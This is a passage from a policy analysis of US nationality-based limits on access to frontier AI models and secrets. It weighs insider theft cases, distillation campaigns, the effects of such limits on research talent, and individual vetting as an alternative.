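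The coercion argument is the most serious of these, but citizenship is only a rough guide to who can be coerced. A Chinese engineer who becomes an American loses her Chinese citizenship under Chinese law, so Article 7 of the 2017 law no longer applies to her, but her parents are as exposed as before. The deemed-export rule leaves out Chinese citizens with green cards, while the June order covered Norwegians with no relatives in any hostile country. The 2017 law adds less to the argument than its critics suggest, because a government willing to threaten someone's parents doesn't need a law to do it. There appears to be no public case of family pressure making an employee of a US AI company hand over its secrets.

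### Insiders

The best-documented theft is Linwei Ding's. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) describes him as a Chinese national whom Google hired in 2019. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), prosecutors accused him of copying over 500 confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account in the year from May 2022. The files described Google's AI chips, the links between them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China that proposed to train large AI models, and he applied to a Chinese government talent programme.

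In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that the evidence merely suggested an intent "to make money off the Chinese government". Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the thefts.

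A ban on Chinese citizens working with Google's AI infrastructure would have stopped Ding, but the actual rules might not have. If he had a green card, the deemed-export rule did not cover him, and BIS exempted deemed exports from the chip controls it introduced in October 2022. An order like the June one would not have stopped him, because that order covered two finished models and he took designs for the computers that train models. Google could have stopped the uploads, regardless of his nationality, by blocking transfers of confidential files to personal accounts.

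Ding's case is also a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from the number of prosecutions. In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. If investigators look harder at people with ties to China, court records will exaggerate the Chinese share of thefts.

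The second prominent case involves Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025 and whom the FBI arrested in October 2026. According to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a conference room. Executives discussed confidential research in that room, and Alfozan had no authority to attend meetings there. Tucker (2026) reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* that OpenAI saw no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

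Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit a Saudi former OpenAI engineer, accused of bugging a conference room, for an AI venture. They also say a Saudi military official paid for the engineer's wife and son to leave the country the day after his arrest. His lawyers reply that he had booked family leave in Saudi Arabia more than two weeks before the alleged bugging and planned to return (ABC News, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*, 2026). No court has tried the case. A judge granted him $1 million bail, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). Prosecutors then asked to return him to custody, and a hearing was due on December 3 (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*).

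Alfozan's lawyers say he has been a permanent resident since 2020 and had an interview for US citizenship scheduled for November. If so, neither the deemed-export rule nor the June order would have applied to him. Only a ban on all non-citizens would have kept him out, and he might have become a citizen within months.

In February 2026 a grand jury indicted three engineers in San Jose, two sisters and the husband of one of them, for allegedly stealing trade secrets about processor security and other technologies. The Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* alleges that they took files from Google and other companies to unauthorised places, including Iran. It does not state their citizenship. Google's security systems caught one sister in August 2023, and the company cut off her access. Prosecutors say she and her husband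 then spent months photographing screens showing material already copied from Google and secrets from his employer. This supports keeping risky people out, because software that blocks copying cannot stop someone from photographing a screen.

Export law does not help a company that loses its methods to an American competitor, and some alleged thefts are of this kind. In August 2025, xAI sued its former researcher Xuechen Li. According to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI alleges in its complaint that he admitted in writing that he had taken secrets about its Grok model to bring to OpenAI.

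### Hacking and smuggled chips

The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds its models, and OpenAI believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. No state appears to have been publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights by hacking. Edouard Harris, whose firm had written a report on AI risks for the State Department, told The Washington Times (2024) that American AI work was "being stolen on a routine basis". If he was right, most of the thefts have not been made public.

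A nationality rule does not stop a hacker who breaks in from outside. It could help in one case, when a foreign intelligence service forces an employee to hand over a password, but a fake login page can fool an employee of any citizenship.

Smuggling involves hardware, and researchers play little part in it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists smuggled chips and remote access to foreign hardware among the ways Chinese developers make up for their shortage of computing power. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over exports to China, and that Taiwanese prosecutors detained an Nvidia employee in a smuggling investigation. Limits on who may see a model would not have affected either case, since smuggled chips help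 a rival train its own models regardless of who works in American laboratories.

### Distillation

In an advisory on September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberInsider names them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had sent millions of requests to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The advisory lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised the requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

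Anthropic had already described such campaigns in February. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures as 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts could have passed for ordinary busy customers.

The American companies did not serve customers in China, so these accounts already broke one rule. A ban on Chinese citizens would be another rule for the same people to evade. It could work if every customer had to prove their identity, since 24,000 convincing identities are hard to obtain. But most of the benefit would then come from knowing that a real person stood behind each account. A nationality ban alone wouldn't stop a team of Canadians from collecting the answers for a Chinese company. The agencies didn't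 mention nationality in their advice. According to MeriTalk, they recommended that companies get better at spotting unusual accounts, subtly alter answers to suspected distillers and share intelligence with one another.

How much the distillers gained is uncertain. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, US officials said the company had trained it on Claude Fable 5's answers. Moonshot denied distilling it from other models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought the timeline made any influence from Fable 5 unlikely. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days in June and then for only two weeks before Kimi K3 appeared, which supports Lambert's view but does not rule out distillation from older models.

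The table applies two versions of a nationality rule to each case. Both cover staff and their access to all kinds of secrets, which makes them broader than the June order.

| Case | Citizenship on record | Outcome by early December 2026 | Rule that exempts green-card holders | Rule that excludes all non-citizens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Chinese | Theft convictions stand; espionage convictions overturned | Would have stopped him if he had no green card | Would have stopped him |
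| Alfozan, OpenAI | Saudi; US permanent resident, according to his lawyers | Charged, not tried | No effect | Would have kept him out until he became a citizen |
| Three chip engineers, Google and others | Not stated by the Justice Department | Indicted in February | Unclear | Unclear |
| Li, xAI | Unclear | Company's lawsuit | Unclear; the alleged recipient was American | Unclear |
| OpenAI forum | Hacker not identified | No known charges | No effect | No effect |
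| Chip smuggling | Unclear | Charges and detentions | No effect | No effect |
| Distillation by six companies | Chinese companies; account holders not identified | Government accusation; Moonshot denies distilling Kimi K3 | Little effect without identity checks | Little effect without identity checks |

Some analysts see these routes as parts of one effort. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from a think tank allied with President Trump, argues that Chinese developers steal technology with the support of the Communist Party's security apparatus. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood said that the methods could escalate and that the government should prepare for methods China has not yet used. That possibility is a good reason to take the insider threat seriously even though few insiders have been caught. But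 if one organiser directs all the routes, it can switch between them, so closing one route gives less protection than the case for each rule assumes.

### How many people a rule excludes for each thief

The following calculation uses invented numbers. It shows how the result depends on them and does not estimate the real risk.

Suppose 1,000 people at a company can reach its model weights or secret methods, and 300 of them are foreign citizens without green cards. A rule like the June order, applied to all the company's secrets, would exclude those 300. If 1 in 1,000 of them would steal something important over the next five years, the expected number of thieves in the group is 0.3. On average, the rule would exclude 1,000 people for each thief it stops, and there is about a three-in-four chance that none of the 300 people excluded at this company would have stolen anything important.

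The company then has to fill the jobs, and some Americans steal too. If the replacements are a quarter as likely to steal as the people they replace, they add 0.075 expected thefts, so the rule prevents 0.225, or one for every 1,330 people it excludes. If they are just as likely to steal, it prevents none.

| Assumed risk per foreign employee over five years | Expected thieves among the 300 | People excluded per thief stopped | People excluded per theft prevented, with replacements a quarter as risky |
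|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03 | 10,000 | About 13,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3 | 1,000 | About 1,330 |
| 1 in 100 | 3 | 100 | About 130 |

The risk probably differs between countries. Suppose 50 of the 300 come from a hostile state and each has a 1 in 100 chance of stealing, while the other 250 each have a 1 in 1,000 chance. Excluding the 50 removes an expected 0.5 thieves, or one for every 100 people excluded. Excluding the other 250 removes another 0.25, or one for every 1,000 people excluded. The June order was inefficient in this way because it treated Canadians and Russians alike.

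A rule that excludes many people can still be reasonable, because one theft could be extremely costly. If losing a model would do $10 billion of damage, the middle row of the table implies that excluding each person is worth about $7.5 million over five years (0.00075 × $10 billion). Many employers would give up an ordinary engineer for that, though perhaps not the person whose ideas make the next model work. If the rival could get most of the same abilities by distillation, the theft might add only $1 billion of damage, and excluding each person would be worth about $750,000. Disagreements about nationality rules are often about the chance of theft and the damage it would do, and nobody has measured either.

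The calculation also overstates the rule's benefit by assuming that a foreign service gives up when its recruit loses access. The service could instead approach a permanent resident or an American with debts.

### The cybersecurity leaders' letter

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter against the June order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported over 40 signatures on the evening of Sunday, June 14, and Reuters' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic’s security models* (2026) reported more than 50 the next day. The number later passed 100. The signatories included Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, and the computer scientist Paul Vixie.

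Their letter said the bypass that alarmed officials only let Fable 5 review code for security flaws, which they did not consider an offensive ability. SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that they said other models could do the same, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi. They called Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Anyone can download Kimi, so the order could not keep that ability from a Chinese intelligence officer. Security teams need it to find weaknesses before attackers do, and the letter said the order had taken "the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

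If several other models are about as good, defenders did not lose much in June either. The letter therefore makes a stronger case that the order achieved little than that it did serious harm in 18 days.

Defenders of the order have several replies. Lutnick was worried about military intelligence services, which have the staff to turn a small advantage into real attacks. In the AI Security Institute's April tests, Mythos Preview clearly outperformed the next best model on a simulated company network, though GPT-5.5 had since narrowed the gap. And the existence of other dangerous models could be a reason to restrict more of them. This last argument works for closed models such as GPT-5.5 but not for Kimi, an open model that nobody can recall.

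The government's position would be stronger if it had objected before the release. Dawn reported that, according to a person close to Anthropic, officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment. If so, the bypass was the main change, and a company can usually fix a bypass faster than it can check its customers' citizenship.

### Should basic security come first?

Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that AI companies compared their security with that of "random tech startups" and could barely keep out amateur hackers, let alone China's Ministry of State Security. Companies have had two years to improve since then, but his argument still bears on which protections should come first. If a state can break in and copy the weights, excluding foreign staff leaves them exposed. Good security would also protect against insiders of every nationality. A company can keep weights on a few isolated machines,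 require two people to approve any copy, and watch for large transfers. Such measures are meant to catch activity like Ding's uploads, which went on for a year.

Supporters of nationality rules answer that companies can use them alongside technical measures. Technical measures take months to build, while a rule about people can take effect the same day, as it did in June. Some employees also need the secrets to do their jobs, and access controls don't protect against people who are authorized to have access. The San Jose indictment somewhat supports this argument.

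The reply best supports a narrow rule for the few people who can copy weights or know the most valuable methods. It gives little support to a rule that also covers a foreign engineer who sends questions to a model and gets answers back. Such an engineer can take no more than a customer can, and the company can see every request. Even people alarmed about espionage disagree about broad exclusions. The Cipher Brief's *America's Research Labs Are Wide Open to Espionage*, an opinion article that urges much tougher screening, calls blanket bans a "draconian" quick fix.

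### Evidence that is secret or missing

The government has not published the findings that led to the June order or the evaluation that ended it. Officials may have intelligence about foreign services recruiting AI researchers, and they would have good reasons to keep it secret. But outsiders can't judge how strong secret evidence is, so officials can't settle the argument for them by appealing to it.

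Companies know of some thefts that the public does not, because they often prefer to dismiss an employee quietly. A trial can frighten investors and reveal more about the stolen technology. The public learned of the Li case because xAI chose to sue. Spies who are never caught produce no cases, so the known cases overrepresent careless people. Ding, for example, moved files through his employer's own cloud service, and cameras recorded Alfozan near the room.

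The rules' successes are just as hard to see. If the deemed-export rule deterred a foreign intelligence service from placing someone at an AI company, no record would show it. Refused licences are weak evidence of success, because BIS doesn't have to show that the person it refused would have stolen anything.

Two missing sets of figures would help more than most. AI companies do not publish how many people can access their weights or how many of them are foreign citizens, and there is no public count of confirmed thefts by the thief's citizenship and immigration status. An agency could collect both in confidence and release only the totals. These would leave out undetected thefts, but they would replace the invented figure of 300 and part of the guesswork about risk.

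## What do the restrictions cost science?

The harm to science from keeping researchers out is easier to study than the thefts this prevents, because papers, degrees and job changes can be counted, while spies try to leave no trace. But nobody appears to have measured how much the June 2026 order, or any other limit on access to AI models, has harmed research. The evidence has to come from figures on who does AI research in the United States and from studies of earlier campaigns against Chinese influence in American science.

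### How much US AI research depends on people from abroad

About 70 percent of the leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, according to CSET's *Voices of Innovation*. Among people who published AI papers from a US institution between 2010 and 2021, CSET selected the 100 with the most papers, the 100 with the most citations and the 100 with the highest h-index, a score that rewards having many frequently cited papers. Without duplicates, the three lists contained 217 people, including 50 from China, 14 from India, 10 from Britain and 9 from Taiwan.

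The group is only 217 people, and by September 2022 most were late in their careers or retired. A single degree from a foreign university was enough to put someone in the 70 percent. CSET did not try to determine anyone's immigration status. Many of these people have probably become citizens or permanent residents, whom neither the deemed-export rule nor the June order would affect.

Younger researchers are more exposed to the restrictions. Non-citizens earn nearly half of the AI-related doctorates awarded by US universities, according to the Biden White House's *AI Talent Report* (January 2025). An older CSET report put the foreign share of all graduate students in AI-related programmes at two-thirds, and found that the number of American students in them had not grown since 1990. Most foreign graduates of the top doctoral programmes plan to apply for permanent residence or citizenship,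 but they remain foreign persons under export law until they get it. Chinese and Indian applicants can wait years because the United States limits the number of green cards for people from each country.

The National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024) reports that about 58 percent of computer and mathematical scientists with doctorates were born abroad. It acknowledges that relying on foreign-born scientists carries economic and security risks, but concludes that the United States will not train enough scientists of its own for the foreseeable future.

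### Where AI researchers work

The best data on researchers' movement come from NeurIPS, the AI conference. The think tank MacroPolo sampled researchers with accepted papers and recorded where they earned their first degree, went to graduate school and worked. It used the country of the first degree as a stand-in for nationality, so a Chinese citizen who went to college in Boston counts as American.

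MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) covers the 2022 conference. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) continued the series with more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 conference. The 2019 column below comes from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), which went back to MacroPolo's first sample.

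| Authors of NeurIPS papers | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | 57% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Chinese-educated authors who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

Small differences between the columns mean little. Sheehan and Zhuang give 42 percent for the United States in 2022, while Carnegie gives 46, and Carnegie used AI tools to classify a much larger sample than MacroPolo's. Such differences are too small to explain the main trend, which is that China now educates most of the conference's authors and keeps more of them than before.

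American institutions still rely heavily on researchers who leave China. According to The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*, 38 percent of authors at US institutions in 2022 had a first degree from China and 37 percent had one from the United States. By 2025 the Chinese share had risen by four percentage points.

Other figures attributed to MacroPolo warrant caution. Just Security credits it with finding that 38 percent of authors at recent conferences studied in China and that 72 percent of Chinese-educated researchers work at US institutions. Neither figure is in MacroPolo's own tracker, but both match *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, a page on a website that uses MacroPolo's name. The same page puts the share of Chinese-educated researchers who work in China at 11 percent, while Carnegie found 69 percent.

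### What the 30-to-1 ratio measures

In October 2026, news outlets reported that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States, only one had gone the other way. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, called this move "the opposite journey", and IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) called it a "reverse move from the United States to China". A reader could easily conclude that 30 Chinese researchers come to America for each one who goes home.

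Carnegie compared the number of authors with a Chinese first degree who worked in the United States in 2025 with the number of authors with an American first degree who worked in China. It did not count moves or returns, so the ratio leaves out people like Yang Zhilin, who founded the Chinese AI company Moonshot. He took his first degree in Beijing and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, then went back to China. The ratio would not change if a thousand people did the same.

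Part of the imbalance comes from the size of the two groups. The 2025 sample had about 4.4 times as many Chinese-educated authors as American-educated ones, so the ratio would be about 4.4 to 1 even if both groups were equally likely to work in the other country. The actual ratio was 30 to 1, so a Chinese-educated author was about seven times as likely to work in the United States as an American-educated author was to work in China.

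The ratio fell to 46 to 1 in 2022, but the sample was much smaller that year and can have included only very few American-educated authors in China. Two or three people could have changed the ratio a good deal, so the fall does not show that Chinese researchers are going home. Even so, the ratio shows that China recruits few American-trained outsiders.

### The China Initiative

The Justice Department started the China Initiative in 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage, and dropped the name in early 2022. In practice it mostly pursued academics of Chinese origin who had not disclosed links with Chinese institutions on grant applications. The department investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged about two dozen. In the best-known case, agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021. Prosecutors dropped all charges a year later, after his laboratory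 had closed and his research group broken up.

In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) used the addresses on 2.3 million papers to estimate how many scientists of Chinese origin moved back to China each year, and surveyed 1,304 such scientists at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of those surveyed, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent now wanted to avoid applying for them. Engineers and computer scientists, the group closest to AI, were more likely than others to want to avoid grants.

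The survey probably overstates the fear. Xie and colleagues ran it for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group formed in response to Chen's case, and people with a grievance had more reason to answer. The researchers themselves say the likely biases exaggerate the harm. Two earlier surveys found similar results but were open to similar biases.

The publication data are more reliable but harder to interpret, because returns were rising long before 2018. By then the number of junior scientists returning to China each year was already four to five times its 2005–2010 level. It reached five to six times that level in 2021, except in the life sciences. Chinese universities were also offering more money and better laboratories in those years. The initiative may have sped up the trend, but most scientists of Chinese origin stayed.

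### The NIH investigations

The best-designed study covers medical research. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health began asking universities about scientists who might have hidden foreign funding. By July 2021 the known cases involved 214 scientists, and 90 percent concerned money or activities in China.

In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) compared two groups of US life scientists: 35,140 who had written papers with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014, and 78,086 who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries but not in China. They measured how each group's output changed after 2018 and attributed the difference between the two changes to the investigations. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affected both groups equally.

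Scientists with past links to China published about 2 percent fewer papers than they otherwise would have, and citations to their work fell by about 10 percent. Work with partners in other countries did not make up for the lost Chinese collaborations. In interviews, 12 scientists described the reasons. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years. Others no longer started projects with Chinese partners because a mistake on a form now seemed dangerous, and some had changed their research topics.

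The main difficulty is the pandemic, which could have hurt work with China more than work with France. The gap between the groups opened in 2019, before the pandemic, so the pandemic is less likely to explain the whole effect. Jia and colleagues also cannot tell whether the affected papers were worse or whether other scientists had become reluctant to cite them.

According to *Pandora's Box*, a column on health research, the NIH director later conceded part of the criticism, acknowledging that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers.

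### Students and US-China tension

In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues used CVs and publication records in a before-and-after comparison to estimate how rising tension between the United States and China affected ethnically Chinese students and scientists. They found that the students became 15 percent less likely to enter US doctoral programmes and 4 percent less likely to stay after graduating. Ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States became 8 to 11 percent less productive, and 10 percent more of them left.

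They argue that changes in the law cannot explain all of this and that many people reacted to a sense of hostility. But other things changed for Chinese students in the same years. If better jobs at home persuaded some of them not to go abroad, this kind of comparison could wrongly count their decisions as an effect of tension.

*Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) traced the careers of 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States. Their number has grown by about 10 percent a year since 2000, and about half took up their posts after 2018. The study treats this as a sign of damage because so few of the professors are in the middle or late stages of their careers, but fast hiring by computer science departments could produce the same numbers. The study also counts only current professors, so it can't show how many left.

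### What carries over to AI models

These studies cover grants, prosecutions, collaborations and student careers, mostly outside AI. None covers what happens when a researcher loses access to a model.

The sizes of these effects can't be used to predict what restricting AI models would do. Medical scientists' output fell partly because they lost federal money and Chinese partners, and Jia and colleagues found larger declines in fields that depended more on NIH funding. An engineer at an AI company has no federal grant to lose. Access to a model can also be restored overnight, as it was in July, while a broken collaboration may take years to rebuild. And the earlier campaigns singled out people with ties to China, so they aren't evidence of how a Canadian or an Indian would react to a rule that covers every foreigner.

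In AI, as in other fields, restrictions probably affect many more people than they directly target. Jia and colleagues found a decline across 35,140 scientists, about 164 for each known investigation, and it was no worse at universities where journalists had reported cases. People changed their behaviour because they thought they might be next. Foreign researchers in AI have a similar reason to worry, since BIS can send another letter to any company without warning. But this is an inference from other fields, and the size of any such effect in AI is unknown.

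### What the June shutdown interrupted

The June order most directly affected Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom had presumably helped build the models it restricted. They lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks and to Fable 5 for 18 days, 12 of them weekdays, but could still work on other models.

Few outside researchers' experiments can have depended on Fable 5 when the order came, because the model had been on sale for only three days. An order three months after the release would have stopped studies partway through. No one appears to have published a count of delayed projects.

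The order may have mattered more for what people came to expect. Just Security cites a report by The Information that the order revived fears across the industry of a crackdown on foreign talent. Those fears could lead employers to hire fewer people on visas, but AI companies do not publish the hiring figures that would show this.

### Surveys and departures

Surveys of AI researchers cover visas, not access to models. In 2021, 69 percent of US-based respondents said that visa and immigration problems were a serious obstacle to good AI research, according to *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025). Foreign researchers therefore had reasons to hesitate about the United States years before the June order.

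Another survey asked international students about a 2025 proposal to limit student visas to four years, which is shorter than most doctorates. Of those who planned to finish a doctorate and stay in the country, 18 percent said they definitely would not have come under the limit, and 31 percent said they probably would not have. People often react less strongly to a real rule than to an imagined one. Some observers had expected foreign enrolment to fall sharply in autumn 2025, but Kraus reports that early government data showed a milder effect.

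Some well-known AI scientists have left the United States. Song-Chun Zhu, who ran a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced in 2019 that he would return to China, and later became dean of an AI institute at Peking University. A widely shared Chinese article thanked Donald Trump for sending him back, which shows how some Chinese readers explained the move but doesn't establish Zhu's own reasons.

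Yang Zhilin's return in 2023 also came before the US government restricted any AI model. Sheehan and Zhuang do not claim that hostility drove him out, and note that people leave for varied and often personal reasons. His case shows how much the United States can lose when one researcher leaves, since many American start-ups now build on Moonshot's Kimi models. There appears to be no public case of a researcher leaving the United States because of the June order.

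### Why the losses may be small

Sheehan and Zhuang offer the best evidence that most Chinese AI researchers in the US have stayed. MacroPolo's 2019 sample included 100 people with a Chinese first degree who worked or studied at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Those years included most of the China Initiative, the pandemic and the start of the second Trump administration.

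With only 100 people, the true share could be about seven percentage points higher or lower. The count also uses the location of the employer's headquarters, so someone who moved from Seattle to an American company's laboratory in Beijing would still count as having stayed. Neither problem could hide a mass departure. The ten who went to Chinese institutions were unusually strong, though. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities.

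Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, a brief for the Quincy Institute think tank, reports that 83 percent of the Chinese citizens who earned US science and engineering doctorates in 2017–19 were still in the United States in 2023. The usual range for earlier graduates was 85 to 95 percent.

Growth in the field has also hidden any loss. MacroPolo's 2019 sample implies that roughly 3,000 NeurIPS authors worked at US institutions that year, and Carnegie's figures imply nearly 9,000 did in 2025. The American share fell because the number in China grew faster.

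These figures provide little information about people who never came. In Simon's data, the number of Chinese students in the United States fell from a peak of 372,000 in 2019 to about 266,000 in 2024–25, though the pandemic accounts for some of the drop. Carnegie attributes the rise in researchers who stay in China to the country's booming AI industry and tighter American visa rules, but does not say how much each contributed. Most authors in the 2025 data chose where to study years earlier, so the data would hardly reflect that year's visa changes and research funding cuts yet, let alone the June order.

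Export controls on models are also a small part of the obstacles foreign researchers face. In June scientists could still use other models and publish, and much AI research doesn't require the most capable model available. The main exceptions are studies of the newest models' capabilities, including allied governments' safety tests, and work in which researchers rely on a model to write code or plan experiments. Losing access will do more harm as more researchers work that way.

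A Chinese researcher who stays in Beijing can still publish, so a loss to the United States may not be a loss to science as a whole. Flynn and colleagues found no drop in productivity among researchers in China comparable to the one in the United States. But Jia and colleagues found signs that both countries lost, since the fields that the NIH investigations hurt most also grew more slowly in China.

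Even a large loss of students might do little to hold China back, if that is the aim. Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, summarises a study from the Hoover Institution and Stanford that found China now produces researchers for its leading models who have never studied, worked or published abroad. This finding also weakens the claim that restrictions are driving China's progress, because many of these researchers might have stayed at home whatever Washington did.

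## Could checks on individuals replace rules based on nationality?

Checks on individuals could provide much of the protection of a nationality rule while excluding far fewer people, but US law would have to change before they could replace it. The deemed-export rule depends on a person's citizenship or permanent residence, regardless of their record. An employer that has investigated a Chinese engineer and found nothing of concern still needs a licence before showing her technology controlled for export to China. Companies can already choose their own checks for work that needs no licence, which includes most work on language models.

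### A check that grows with access

Khawam and Schnabel propose a detailed system of individual checks for AI companies in their July 2026 Just Security article. They want employers to match each check to the harm a person could do with the access their job requires. US agencies already grade their own jobs this way.

| What the employee can reach | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work with no special access | Immigration status and the government's restricted-party lists |
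| Unreleased models, or tests of whether a model helps with weapons or hacking | A review of the person's foreign contacts |
| Raw model weights that the person could move, or safeguards the person could disable | Vetting modelled on government security clearances, repeated during employment |

For the most sensitive jobs, companies could adapt SEAD-4, the guidelines US agencies use to decide who gets a security clearance. These cover foreign influence, a preference for another country, and money troubles that could make someone easy to bribe. Employees would fill in a detailed questionnaire, and the company would keep checking them after they were hired.

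A company might employ a Brazilian who builds the billing page, an Indian who runs hacking tests on an unreleased model, and an American who manages the servers that hold the weights. An order like the June one would shut out the Brazilian and the Indian but not the American. If the company based its checks on access alone, the American would face the strictest one. Khawam and Schnabel write mainly about foreign staff, but their reasoning applies equally to citizens.

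Some companies have begun to watch their staff more closely. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs and that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. Anthropic told the newspaper that it vets its personnel strictly. According to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026), Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work by mid-November, up from 14 in all of 2025 and nine in 2024. Neither article gives the refusal rate or explains whether foreign staff face stricter checks than Americans.

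The hypothetical company from the earlier calculation gives a rough comparison. It had 1,000 people with access to secrets, 300 of them foreign. If 1 in 1,000 of the foreign employees would steal secrets and their replacements were a quarter as likely to do so, excluding the foreign employees would prevent an expected 0.225 thefts.

Suppose the company instead vets all 1,000 people, the other 700 are also a quarter as risky as the 300 the nationality rule excludes, and the check catches half the thieves but wrongly rejects 5 percent of honest people. Vetting then cuts the expected number of thieves, 0.475, by about 0.24, and the replacements for the 50 honest people it rejects add back about 0.01. The company gets roughly the same protection as the nationality rule and loses 50 people instead of 300. But if the check catches only one thief in four, it prevents less than half as many thefts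 as the nationality rule. There appear to be no published catch rates for AI companies, so a company choosing between the two has to partly guess how good the checks are.

### The precedent in the arms rules

The best legal precedent is in the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the stricter set of US export rules. Section 126.18 covers foreign companies that have US approval to receive weapons data and that employ people from other countries. Before 2011, these companies in effect had to collect their employees' nationalities and countries of birth. When the State Department changed the rule, it cited the administrative burden and conflicts with other countries' privacy, labour and human rights laws, according to the law firm Akin Gump's alert *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees* (2011).

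The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* offers such a company two routes. Its employees can hold a security clearance from the host government, or the company can screen them for "substantive contacts" with countries on the State Department's list, which includes China, and have them sign a non-disclosure agreement. Substantive contacts include:

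- regular travel to a listed country, or a home there;
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals;
- business relationships with people from there, or a salary from there;
- continued allegiance to the country, or other conduct that suggests a risk of diversion.

The company must keep its screening records for five years and show them to the State Department on request.

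Under the regulation, nationality does not "in and of itself" prohibit access. But if an employee has substantive contacts with people from the most restricted countries, the company must presume a risk of diversion unless the State Department decides otherwise. Suppose a German company with approved US drawings employs an Indian engineer and a Chinese one. The Indian engineer has no links to any of the most restricted countries and passes. The Chinese engineer phones his parents in Shanghai every Sunday, which looks like continuing contact with nationals of one of those countries, so he probably cannot see the drawings without a State Department ruling.

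Companies also have to guess how much contact is too much. DDTC, the State Department office that runs the ITAR, called the test a "discretionary standard" in its answers to exporters. Section 126.18 also keeps a nationality list, in another paragraph that lets approved companies share data with employees whose only nationalities are from NATO or European Union members, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland, with no review of their contacts.

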